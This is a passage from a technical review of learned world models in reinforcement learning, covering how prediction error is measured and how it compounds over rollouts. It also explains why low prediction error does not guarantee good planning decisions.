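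The mismatch also occurred in the other direction. On the same task, LeWorldModel's predictions from images accounted for 97% of the variation ten steps ahead, but the planner that used them scored only 151. The paper presents its results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, not as proof that every latent world model has this problem. The random test actions also take Dreamer 3 and TD-MPC2 away from the behaviour their own policies produce, as the outside controller does in Pong.

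Dreamer 4 is the main evidence on the other side, because its policy improved inside a frozen model without new experience. Murphy attributes this to a more expressive model and a large, diverse set of recordings. Dreamer 4 learned from more than a thousand times as many hours of play as the agents in the Pong study. Its policy also began as an imitation of human players, so it never had to learn from scratch inside the model.

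## Measuring how far ahead the model predicts correctly

In the closed-loop Pong videos, all five frozen models go wrong within 512 steps, but the videos don't show how soon this happens. An open-loop test can measure how soon, because every predicted frame has a recorded frame to compare it with.

### The open-loop protocol

Hafner and colleagues used the same format in the first Dreamer paper and in Dreamer 3's maze test. The model receives the first 5 images of an episode it has not trained on, then predicts the next 45 steps from the recorded actions alone. In an Atari game where each action lasts four frames, 45 steps cover three seconds of play.

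The paper shows the results as images from two episodes, too few to estimate how often the model fails. Repeating the test on many held-out episodes would allow that estimate, and plotting the error at each step would show when the predictions get worse. A single average over the 45 steps can be the same for a model that is slightly wrong throughout and one that is right for 30 steps and then fails.

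The number of context frames also matters. Five frames are enough to work out a ball's velocity, but not the layout of a maze or how slippery a floor is. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its models 32 observations before a 64-step prediction.

Prediction errors should also be compared with those of simple baselines. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested recurrent models of a walking four-legged robot against three baselines, which predicted the average of the training data, held the last observed state, or repeated a periodic pattern. Over 368 steps, a model trained only on one-step predictions had a normalised error of 3.8, while the training average had 0.94. The same design trained on its own rollouts had 0.54. Comparing only the two models would not have shown that the first was worse than predicting the training average. Singh also counted only non-overlapping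 test windows as separate evidence, which left 20 windows of 400 steps from ten recorded episodes.

### What the measures register

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared pixel error | The values of matching pixels | Small objects |
| PSNR | The same error on a logarithmic scale | Small objects |
| SSIM | Local patterns of brightness and contrast | Whether a displaced object is still plausible |
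| Fréchet video distance (FVD) | The statistics of predicted and real videos as groups | Whether a video follows from its own actions |
| Reward error | Predicted and real rewards | Anything that doesn't affect the reward |
| Likelihood | The probability the model gave to what happened | Small objects, if it covers whole images |
| Latent distance | The predicted latent state and the one inferred from real frames | Anything the latent state omits |

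For pixel values between 0 and 1, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error).

In the earlier example of a one-pixel white ball on a black 64 by 64 image, a prediction that leaves the ball out gets one pixel in 4,096 wrong and has a PSNR of 36.1 decibels. A prediction that puts the ball one pixel away from its true position gets two pixels wrong and has a PSNR of 33.1 decibels. Leaving the ball out therefore scores better than putting it almost in the right place. Both scores are well above the 25.0 decibels that Dreamer 3 reached in the largest maze.

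Leaving out the static background makes such errors easier to detect. For this reason, *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) computed PSNR and SSIM only in the moving areas of the images. But neither measure agrees well with human judgement. In *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018), the models that people rated best generally did not have the best scores on standard measures.

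FVD is better at detecting unrealistic videos, but not at detecting wrong responses to actions. *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) used PSNR, SSIM and FVD together with human ratings and a comparison of features from a vision network. According to *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020), no single metric measures whether predictions look realistic, are plausible and cover all possible outcomes.

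Reward error is most useful when rewards are frequent. In Pong, where they are rare, a model that always predicts zero is right at nearly every step. Even with frequent rewards, a model with low reward error can still predict the dynamics badly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the running cheetah task, all with reward errors between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had one of the lowest reward errors but was the worst at predicting how actions change the physical quantities that matter for the task.

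When a simulator provides the true positions and velocities, one can train a small network, called a readout, to extract them from the latent state and so measure the prediction error in meaningful units. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) rescales each physical quantity to run from 0 to 1, so that quantities with large numerical values don't dominate the total error. With Dreamer 3, Vakalis could reliably extract the current task quantities only from the posterior's probabilities, not from the sampled z, its most likely value or h.

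### Making latent distances comparable

Latent distance needs no decoder, but each model has its own units. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, divide it by the average distance between the latent states of unrelated situations:

scaled distance = ‖predicted state − state inferred from the real observation‖ / average distance between unrelated states.

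A scaled distance of 1 means the prediction is no closer to the true state than a randomly chosen state would be. Suppose model A is off by 2 and its unrelated states are 10 apart, while model B is off by 0.5 and its unrelated states are 1 apart. Dividing gives scaled distances of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so A predicts its own latent states better, although its raw distance is four times as large.

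Li, Zhang and colleagues' results show that raw distances between latent states can be misleading. Their model, Koopman Dreamer, replaces Dreamer 3's recurrent network with a more constrained one. On nine simulated control tasks, its squared error in the deterministic latent state was 89% lower than Dreamer 3's over 64 steps, but its error in predicting observations was only 23% lower. They treat the reduction in observation error as the stronger evidence.

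Even a scaled distance gives all directions in latent space equal importance. Vakalis found an example of this problem in three LeWorldModel runs on the cheetah, by briefly changing the robot's actions and comparing the predicted and true effects five steps later. Across the whole latent code, the predicted change pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 is a perfect match). But the part of the change that encoded the speed of the robot's torso was almost unrelated to the true effect and about twice as large, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

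### Why an average beats a sharp prediction

Suppose the ball is equally likely to bounce up or down. A model that has learned these odds but samples a single future will put the ball in the right place half the time, with no error. Otherwise, two pixels are each wrong by 1, for a squared error of 2 summed over the image, so the average error is 1. A picture with a half-bright ball in both places is wrong by 0.5 at two pixels, so its error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The blurred picture has half the error, although it shows something that never happens in the game.

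This holds for any uncertain quantity. If its true value has variance σ² and the model's distribution is exactly right, the expected squared error of an average over N sampled futures is

σ² (1 + 1/N).

If the true outcome has variance σ², a perfect stochastic model has an expected squared error of 2σ² when scored on one sample and 1.1σ² when scored on the average of ten. The error approaches σ² as more samples are averaged. A perfect stochastic model scored on one sample can therefore have twice the error of a deterministic model that predicts only the average, which gives the deterministic model's blurry predictions a PSNR about 3 decibels higher.

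A common way to evaluate video prediction is to draw 100 futures and score only the one closest to the real video. *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017) argues that this tests whether the predicted futures include the true one, and *Stochastic Latent Residual Video Prediction* (2020) uses the same method. But the best of many samples can be close to the real video even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If a model gives the true outcome a probability of 5%, at least one of 100 samples will contain it 99.4% of the time, so the score barely distinguishes this model from one that gives the true outcome 50%.

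Likelihood distinguishes the two models, with a penalty −ln p of 3.0 nats for the first and 0.69 for the second. The likelihood of a whole 45-step video is hard to compute because it requires summing over every latent path that could have produced the video. The training bound can't replace it because the bound uses a posterior that receives each real frame. An easier method is to pick an event, such as the ball going up, run the prior many times from the same start, and use the share of rollouts with that event as its predicted probability.

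One should also check calibration. Across cases where 70% of the rollouts send the ball up, the real ball should go up about 70% of the time. For continuous quantities with a Gaussian forecast, 68% of the true values should fall within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. A forecast that always gives the long-run frequency of upward bounces can pass this test and still be useless, so one should report calibration alongside likelihood or error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a model can be calibrated on average but not for the particular plans that a planner selects.

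### How small errors compound

In a rollout, each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error. A simple formula captures this:

eₖ = L · eₖ₋₁ + 0.01.

Here eₖ is the error after k steps, with e₀ = 0, and 0.01 is the new error the model adds at each step. L is the factor by which one step of the model stretches or shrinks the difference between two states.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
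|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 7.2 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step and hard to tell apart after five, but after 45 steps the largest error is more than 70 times the smallest. When the initial error is zero and L is not 1, the general solution is 0.01 (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1). *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives this solution in a bound for models of networks.

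*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this kind for a fixed sequence of actions. The bound is a worst case, because L is the most that one step can multiply an error in any state, and errors in different directions can cancel. Real errors also level off. For example, if the table measured the ball's position in screen heights, an error of 7.2 would be impossible. Errors in Pong also grow unevenly. A small error in the ball's height stays small while the ball crosses the screen, but at the paddle it can change the angle of the bounce or turn a hit into a miss.

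Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of stretching directly. The main part of their model's transition is linear, with an adjustable limit on how much it can stretch a state. They trained six versions to predict the flight of a simulated drone among obstacles. Raising the learned stretch factor from 0.943 to 1.026 increased the squared latent error after 64 steps from 0.052 to 2.27. This factor isn't exactly the formula's L, because the model's response to actions adds to it, but the sharp rise in error near 1 fits the theory.

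The version that shrinks differences most strongly, with a factor of 0.849, had the lowest latent error but not the lowest error in the predicted observations. Shrinking removes real information as well as errors. With a factor of L = 0.9, only 0.9% of the difference between two starting situations remains after 45 steps, even if they differ in where an obstacle is.

Dreamer 3's prediction error appears to level off over long rollouts. In the comparison on nine control tasks, its squared error in the observations averaged 0.63 over 64 steps and was 0.80 at the last one. If the error had grown steadily from zero, the final value would have been about twice the average, so most of the growth must have come early. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that changes the rules of simple grid-like worlds, found that the rollout error of a Dreamer 3-style model grew about fourfold by step 16, whereas adding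 an equal error at each step would have made it grow sixteenfold. Leveling off is a good sign only if the error is still low at that point, because it may also mean that the prediction no longer follows the real episode and can't get much worse.

### SmallWorlds: error growth in isolated physical tasks

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured error growth without an agent or rewards. They trained four kinds of model on the same randomly collected episodes: Dreamer 3's RSSM, a transformer, Diffusion Forcing (which generates sequences by removing noise) and MoSim, the rigid-body model from Hao and colleagues. The tasks included isolated physical events, such as a rolling cylinder or a ball circling on a string, along with existing games and robot tasks. Each model received 10 true states and a list of actions, then predicted the next 90 states. The table shows the mean squared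 error for five of the 11 tasks. The units differ between tasks, so errors can be compared only within a row.

| Task | RSSM | Transformer | Diffusion Forcing | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1,095 | 546 | 333 | 2,684 |
| Spinning top | 342 | 64 | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Rolling cylinder | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.0018 | 0.0035 |
| Ball on a string | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| Memory Maze | 2.76 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

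The RSSM came third or last on all 11 tasks. MoSim was usually the most accurate on rigid-body motion and the least accurate on the two Atari games, where things change abruptly.

The ranking is different in the growth curves, which cover three tasks. MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three models depended much less on the horizon. Li, Xia and colleagues suggest that those models gradually lose information about the particular episode and predict from the general dynamics they have learned. If so, the RSSM's flat curve is not a sign of accuracy, since its error was already high. A short test can also favour a model that predicts less well over longer horizons, and MoSim's advantage may disappear if the horizon is long enough.

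This is the most direct comparison of an RSSM with other predictors, and the RSSM performed poorly, but the setting put it at a disadvantage. Each model received the complete physical state, so the RSSM could not benefit from its ability to infer hidden information from images. The physics is deterministic, so sampling z can only add error. The RSSM also used its standard configuration, and three of the study's five authors had helped to create MoSim. The results are good evidence against choosing a standard RSSM for clean physical simulation from full state data, but weaker evidence about predicting from images.

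### Training the decoder on the model's own rollouts

Part of the error in a predicted image can come from the decoder. In standard training, the decoder receives latent states that the encoder has just corrected with a real observation. In a rollout, it decodes states that have drifted away from the ones it was trained on. Latent overshooting trains the prior on longer forecasts, but it doesn't fix this mismatch because it doesn't decode those forecasts.

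Shah and Shrestha's method, rollout-decoded reconstruction, adds one term to the loss. During training, the model runs ahead for K steps without observations, the decoder turns every predicted latent state ẑ into an observation, and the loss compares it with the true observation u:

L_RDR = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ decoder(ẑₜ₊ₖ) − uₜ₊ₖ ‖².

The gradient reaches the decoder, the transition and the encoder, so all three learn from the long rollout.

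They tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, using 64 measurements along a line. Their model combined a simple encoder and decoder with a structured state-space transition. Unlike an RSSM, it had no random latent variables and received no actions. They trained the model on 128-step rollouts.

The researchers measured valid prediction time, which is the time until the error first reaches half of the system's usual standard deviation. The new term raised it from 3.87 to 6.97 time units (about 39 to 70 steps) without adding parameters. For comparison, a prediction that just repeats the starting state had a valid prediction time of 2.4 units. The new term improved the results in all ten configurations planned in advance and in all 30 paired training runs. It made training only 5 to 10% longer.

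The gain came from both the dynamics and the decoder. After 3.9 time units, the scaled latent distance was 0.33 with the new term and 0.39 without it. When both models were at a latent distance of 0.3, the decoded error was 0.28 with the term and 0.38 without it, so the decoder also decoded drifted states more accurately.

A model that predicted the 64 measurements directly, with no latent state, stayed accurate for 7.00 time units. The method therefore corrected a weakness of the latent model but did not make it better than direct prediction. Small errors in this system take about 23 time units to grow by a factor of 2.7, so chaos was not what limited the predictions.

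Singh's robot experiment supports the general idea of training on rollouts. A recurrent model trained on rollouts of its own predictions had a much lower error over 368 steps than one trained on single steps, in all ten held-out episodes. However, it was slightly worse at predicting one step ahead in short test windows.

It is unclear whether this would help an RSSM on images. Hafner and colleagues considered decoding long rollouts for PlaNet but judged that it would take too much computation. Randomness is another obstacle. If the ball can bounce either way, a squared error between one sampled rollout and the recording penalises the model for sampling the other valid outcome, which pushes it towards predicting a blurred average of the two.

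### When the friction changes

A model can also predict smooth, believable motion for conditions that would make the real system fail. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Dreamer 3's rollouts reflect forces such as friction or merely continue the pattern of motion. The study used a simulated walking robot, with joint readings and velocities as input instead of images.

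Their kinematic-consistency error measures how far each predicted state departs from a simple extrapolation of the one before:

E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ x̂ₜ₊₁ − extrapolation(x̂ₜ) ‖².

The main test checks whether E responds to changes in the physics. Here x̂ contains the height and vertical velocity of the robot's body, and the extrapolation assumes constant velocity. A low E doesn't mean the prediction is accurate, because the formula doesn't compare the rollout with what actually happened.

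The researchers varied the friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value and ran 20 rollouts at each of 13 settings. In the simulator, the trained policy's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1 as its gait collapsed. E rose at low friction for the simulator's motion but showed no trend for the 64-step imagined rollouts. The simulator's motion also produced spikes when the feet hit the ground, at times that depended on the friction. The imagined motion was briefly disturbed at the start, then became smooth and looked much the same at every setting.

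The model had trained only at normal friction, so it could not have learned what a slippery floor does. For a more informative control, the researchers trained another Dreamer 3 agent with a different random friction in every episode, covering the whole range. Its imagined rollouts still showed no clear response to friction, while the motion in the simulator did. However, the difference between those two trends was not statistically clear.

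The model also received only five observations before each rollout, covering an eighth of a second, which is less than one full stride. That may be too little to reveal how slippery the floor is, in which case no model could respond correctly. Schäfer and colleagues propose a longer context and identical fixed actions in the simulator and the model, because the policy chose its actions separately in each. Both changes would strengthen the study. As it stands, it is good evidence that smooth motion doesn't indicate correct physics, but weaker evidence that Dreamer 3 can't represent friction.

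### Can disagreement reveal a bad rollout?

In real use, there is no recording of the future to check predictions against, so detecting when they become unreliable requires a signal from the model itself. The usual signal is disagreement among the predictions of an ensemble, which Plan2Explore used to find unfamiliar situations.

Singh tested this on the robot model's published ensemble of five predictors. Disagreement among the predictors ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of the true values fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian forecast. One reason is that the software gives all five predictors the same averaged state at every step, so their separate errors can't accumulate. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%.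 These results come from one robot and one gait.

For an RSSM, even the ranking can fail over long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained RSSMs with Gaussian and with categorical latents on four simulated robot tasks, five times each. They added five networks that predict the next latent state, and used a decoder to extract the robot's body position. They then ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states and replayed the same actions in the simulator.

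The position error grew in both cases. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it correctly started high but quickly fell to the same low level while the predictions remained wrong. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards regions of latent space that the training data covers well. Their evidence for the drift is mostly visual, but they measured the mismatch between error and disagreement for both types of latent.

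Similarly, a rollout in Pong could lose the ball and then continue as an ordinary rally with the ball somewhere else. Each later step would look familiar, so the ensemble's predictions would agree even though the whole rally was wrong. Disagreement measures only how familiar the next step from an imagined state is, so it can't show that the state itself was wrong. The models also overestimated rewards in these rollouts, probably because the trained policy had done well in the familiar regions.

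Keeping the highest disagreement seen so far, instead of the latest value, would preserve the early warning from an unfamiliar start, but it wouldn't help with familiar starts, where no warning appears. Vakalis also found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data, which is a serious drawback in a signal meant to detect when the model has left that data.

### Detecting impossible states

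Another approach is to check whether a predicted state could follow from the previous one. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trains a separate network on real transitions. The network is given the true next latent state with noise added, and learns which direction to move it to remove the noise. A large correction to a state predicted by the world model is then a sign that the state is implausible. This method needs no labelled examples of errors.

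MEND was tested on DINO-WM, which is not an RSSM. DINO-WM's latent state is a grid of 196 vectors, each describing a patch of the image. MEND's detector separated less accurate predictions from more accurate ones with an AUROC of 0.80 in a two-room environment and 0.69 in a maze. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad prediction a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A simpler statistical detector scored 0.65 and 0.63. MEND could also locate the faulty patches, but using it to correct them reduced the one-step latent error by only 6.4% and 3.0%.

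These scores are too low for the detector to certify a rollout as safe. More training is also unlikely to help it catch errors that are physically possible but wrong for the action taken. For example, a ball may bounce up when the action should have sent it down, which is not an impossible event like a ball vanishing. Alrasheed and colleagues tried a second detector that checks whether the predicted change matches the action, but it did no better than chance.

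Transferring MEND to an RSSM would require a new way of locating errors, because h and z have no image patches. The attractor effect suggests a harder problem, since a detector of impossible states would miss many of an RSSM's errors if the rollouts tend to drift into familiar situations through plausible steps. Until someone tests this, the safest way to estimate how far ahead a frozen RSSM can predict is to measure its error curve on held-out episodes that resemble its intended use, though that curve may not hold once the conditions change.

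## Why low prediction error does not guarantee good decisions

An error curve on held-out episodes shows how well a frozen model predicts on average. Choosing an action depends on something narrower, namely which of the available actions leads to the better outcome. A model can be accurate on average and still get that wrong. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. An agent with a learned model solves two optimisation problems in turn:

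- **Training** chooses the model's weights θ to maximise Σ ln p_θ(s′ | s, a), the log-probability of the recorded next states s′.
- **Control** chooses the actions that maximise the sum of predicted rewards.

Training scores each recorded action separately and can't compare it with the alternatives, because the recording doesn't show what they would have led to. Dreamer's reward head has the same limitation.

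Lambert and colleagues lowered a planner's reward without lowering its model's likelihood on validation data. They started with a trained cart-pole model whose planner earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the weights. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they deliberately searched for such changes, the result shows that such models exist, not that ordinary training often produces them. They also compared 1,000 ordinary models of the same task. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the validation data came from expert play, but the relation broke down on data from the full range of states.

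### Two actions and two models

Suppose that one action leads to a return of +1 and another to −1. Model A predicts +3 and +1, and model B predicts 0 for both. The squared error, averaged over the actions, splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + average of (error − average error)².

The squared average is the common error, which all the actions share. The rest is the response error, which differs between actions.

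| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Squared error | Common error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +1 | −1 | – | – | – |
| Model A | +3 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model B has a quarter of model A's prediction error, but an agent that relies on model B can only guess at random and will average a reward of 0. With model A, the agent gets a reward of +1 every time.

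Model B makes the same error as a model that ignores the action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a tendency towards this, called visual inertia, in which a model predicts from regularities in the recordings and responds only weakly when the action changes. Pong makes this more likely because the ball's path doesn't depend on the agent's move for most of a rally.

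An error shared by both actions cancels when a planner compares their predicted returns, but it doesn't always cancel when the planner compares how close their predicted latent states are to a goal. For example, if the goal is at 0 on a line and two actions truly end at 1 and −2, the first action is better. If the model adds 2 to both, it predicts 3 and 0, and the planner picks the second. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error as moving the goal, here from 0 to −2. The error can change the choice only if the shift is comparable to the candidates' distance from the goal.

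### The split in latent world models

Min, Li and colleagues measured the two parts in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (October 2026). They restored a simulator to the same state several times, ran a different action sequence each time, and compared the predicted latent states with the real ones. The four tasks were PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place), TwoRoom (moving between rooms), Reacher (a two-jointed arm) and Cube (a robot arm moving a block). Their main model was LeWorldModel. They also tested Dreamer 3, DINO-WM and two other models that predict codes instead of images, PLDM and PreJEPA.

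In LeWorldModel, common error made up 62–89% of the total, depending on the task and the prediction distance, so total error is a poor measure of how well the model distinguishes between actions. The share also depends on which actions are compared. When the other four models were tested with four action sequences per starting state, response error was larger than common error in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. With 300 similar candidate sequences from a planner's last round, common error was larger in 14 of the 16.

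Min and colleagues tested which part of the error matters for decisions by using the true outcomes to correct one part at a time, which no real planner could do. In six of the 16 combinations, correcting the response error gave a better ranking of the 300 candidates and a better top 30 than correcting the common error, even though it left more total error. Two of the six involved Dreamer 3, on PushT and TwoRoom. In the other ten, at least one comparison was inconclusive or went the other way. In a separate experiment that carried out LeWorldModel's plans, correcting the common error worked better on PushT and Reacher, so neither correction is always better.

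The most striking case is DINO-WM on Reacher, though it comes from a smaller, exploratory sample. Correcting the common error removed 92% of the total error but only raised the rank correlation with the true outcomes from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the other 8% raised it to 0.836.

The size and the direction of a predicted response can go wrong separately. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between actions divided by the size of the true ones, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction). The response error, as a fraction of the true response, is then

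Q = (1 − c²) + (g − c)².

Five model steps (25 simulator steps) ahead on PushT, Dreamer 3 had g = 1.00 and c = 0.33, which gives Q = 1.34. A model that ignored the action would have g = 0 and Q = 1. Dreamer 3's predicted differences were therefore the right size, but their direction was so inaccurate that predicting no difference would have given a lower error. Its predicted differences were more accurate one step ahead, where c was 0.56 and Q was 0.84. Latent models don't always do this badly, since PLDM had a Q of only 0.07 on TwoRoom.

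The formula also shows how training on squared error can weaken a model's response to actions. For a fixed direction, Q is lowest when g equals c. Shrinking Dreamer 3's predicted differences to a third would cut Q from 1.34 to 0.89 without improving their direction. Similarly, extra training with squared error reduced LeWorldModel's g on PushT from 0.71 to 0.25 at 20 steps, with no clear improvement in direction.

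### Training against the response error

Min and colleagues also tried to reduce the response error directly. They trained LeWorldModel's predictor with six objectives on the four tasks, three times each, for a total of 72 runs. On PushT, an objective that rewarded the right direction of response lowered the total error 20 steps ahead by 0.041 compared with ordinary squared-error training. The total fell even though the response error rose by 0.005, because the common error fell by 0.046. This was the only clear reversal of its kind in 40 comparisons, and the model's choice of actions did not get measurably worse.

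The study tested three of the objectives in closed-loop planning, with 256 episodes per task. One of them reduced response error on Reacher by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. Neither of the two new objectives clearly beat ordinary training on any task. The study gives good reasons to measure response error separately, but much weaker evidence that lowering it will improve planning.

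As with TC-WM, LeWorldModel's low latent error was meaningless once its codes collapsed. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the codes spread out, the error fell to about two millionths, but planning success on PushT fell from 92% to 2%.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues followed in November with a measure of the errors that can change a decision. Let ĉₖ be the predicted cost of candidate k, meaning its distance from the goal, and let cₖ be the cost computed from its real outcome. The decision-relevant residual is the largest error that remains after the best possible shift and rescaling of the predictions:

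DRR = min over a > 0 and b of maxₖ | a ĉₖ + b − cₖ |.

They prove that the chosen candidate can be worse than the best one by at most twice this amount. In the example with returns, subtracting 2 makes model A exact, so its residual is 0 and its choice must be right. No shift reduces model B's error, so its residual is 1 and its choice can be the full 2 points worse than the best one.

Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 tested combinations of model, task and training recipe, but the decisions improved by very different amounts. For both DINO-WM on PushT and LeWorldModel on Cube, one recipe reduced the error by 23% on the development data. On separate test data, DINO-WM closed 57% of the gap between its choices and those made with the true outcomes, while LeWorldModel closed 8%. Across all 18 combinations, a normalised version of the residual predicted the improvement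 in decisions with a rank correlation of 0.82. Squared error was less predictive but still useful, with a correlation of 0.61.

### Where image accuracy did track performance

Older evidence is more favorable to prediction accuracy. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared five model designs on seven simulated control tasks. One design predicted only rewards. The other four also predicted images, and differed in whether they predicted forward in pixel space or latent space and whether they computed the reward from the predicted image or the latent state. All five used the same CEM planner and no policy, so policy learning could not affect the comparison.

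Predicting images helped on most tasks. When all the designs learned from the same recordings, the reward-only model scored 217 on the cheetah-running task, while three of the image-predicting models scored around 500. The researchers then built smaller versions of two designs, let each version collect its own data, and correlated prediction errors with scores. A correlation of −1 means that scores rise steadily as errors fall.

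| Task | Image error, pixel-based model | Image error, latent model | Reward error, pixel-based model | Reward error, latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Cartpole swing-up | −0.94 | −0.74 | −0.69 | 0.72 |
| Cartpole balance | −0.93 | −0.81 | −0.85 | 0.93 |
| Walker walk | −0.72 | −0.26 | 0.94 | −0.84 |
| Reacher | −0.36 | −0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Finger spin | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
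| Cup catch | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Image error was closely related to the score for both designs on the cheetah and the two cartpole tasks. It was almost unrelated to the score on the finger task and on cup catch, where every version scored well and the scores varied little. Reward error had no consistent relation to the score, and in several cases the agents with worse reward predictions scored higher.

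Babaeizadeh and colleagues suspect that exploration explains this. A model that overestimates rewards in unfamiliar situations may lead the agent to try them and so collect better data for the next round of training. With shared recordings and no exploration, lower reward error usually went with higher scores. The correlation between reward error and score was −0.98 on the cheetah but +0.86 on cartpole balance.

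These results conflict with the 2026 studies less than they appear to. Making a model much smaller probably raises both its common error and its response error, so the total is a good proxy for both. The later studies compare models of the same size that were trained differently, and there one error can change without the other. I would use image error to reject a poor model, but not to choose between two good ones.

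### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner chooses the action sequence with the highest predicted value, which may be high only because the model is wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts a value of 0 for 999 out of 1,000 action sequences. For the last one, it predicts +1 when the true value is −1. The mean squared error is only 0.004, but the planner will choose that sequence every time. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs. Conversely, they add, an agent may act in ways that never expose the errors of a bad model.

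Even small errors can lead to a poor choice when the planner picks the candidate with the highest prediction. If all the candidates are equally good and each prediction has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest prediction will be too high by about 1.5σ on average with 10 candidates, 2.5σ with 100 and 3.2σ with 1,000. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It applies to CEM because the candidates in the last round are nearly tied, so small errors determine which one is chosen. In tests by Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, adding candidates eventually stopped improving choices based on predictions but kept improving choices based on the true outcomes.

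Several things limit the damage. One is a short horizon, which gives the planner fewer steps in which to combine errors.

Replanning lets the agent abandon a plan when the real outcome differs from the prediction. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured the effect of replanning with JEPA-WM, a model that predicts features from a pretrained vision network. On PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a goal in a maze, executing one plan to the end succeeded in 77% of episodes, and replanning raised this to 91%. On Push-T, with the same large search, replanning added less than one percentage point. The new policies in the frozen Pong models had no such correction from real outcomes during training.

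A third defence is to distrust predictions on which several models disagree. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different random seeds, put their predicted costs on a common scale, and chose the candidate with the lowest value of

average cost + β × standard deviation of the cost across the three models.

With β = 1, averaging over copies of the model and penalizing their disagreement raised LeWorldModel's success on PushT from 89.6% to 92.0%. Giving a single model three times as many candidates, for the same amount of computation, gave 89.3%. But the average gain over nine planned comparisons was only half a percentage point. On fixed sets of candidates, averaging worked better without the penalty, so much of the benefit may come from errors cancelling out. The copies also share most of their errors, which averaging can't remove. In an RSSM, the attractor effect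 can make disagreement an even less reliable sign of error.

### Executing the plans the model rejected

The most direct way to test a model's choices is to execute the alternatives too. At the first decision of each episode, Zhang and Li reset the simulator and executed every candidate sequence from the planner's last round. With a small search on PointMaze, JEPA-WM's planner found at least one successful sequence in 90% of the 144 episodes. The sequence that the model ranked first succeeded in 56%, and a randomly chosen candidate in 34%. The model's ranking was therefore better than random selection, but it often placed a failing sequence above a successful one.

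With a much larger search, the top-ranked sequence succeeded in 76% of episodes and a random one in 77%. The search had already narrowed the candidates to mostly good plans, so the model's final choice made no difference. With replanning, success was about 90% at both search sizes, so the difference between them would not have been visible from the success rate alone.

This test can also show whether bad decisions come from the predictions or from the way candidates are scored. Zhang and Li replaced each predicted latent state with the encoding of what really happened and ranked the candidates again. They measured regret, which is 0 for always picking the best candidate and 1 for picking at random. On PointMaze, regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so bad predictions were the main problem. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even perfect predictions would barely help there, because distance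 in latent space is a poor measure of how close the block is to its target. On Cube, Min and colleagues found that latent distances computed from the real outcomes had almost no relation to where the block ended up in any of the five models.

Ranking candidates better doesn't guarantee that a planner will succeed more often either. Zhang and Li trained two new scoring networks that ranked fixed candidates better than the original distance did, but neither raised the planner's success rate.

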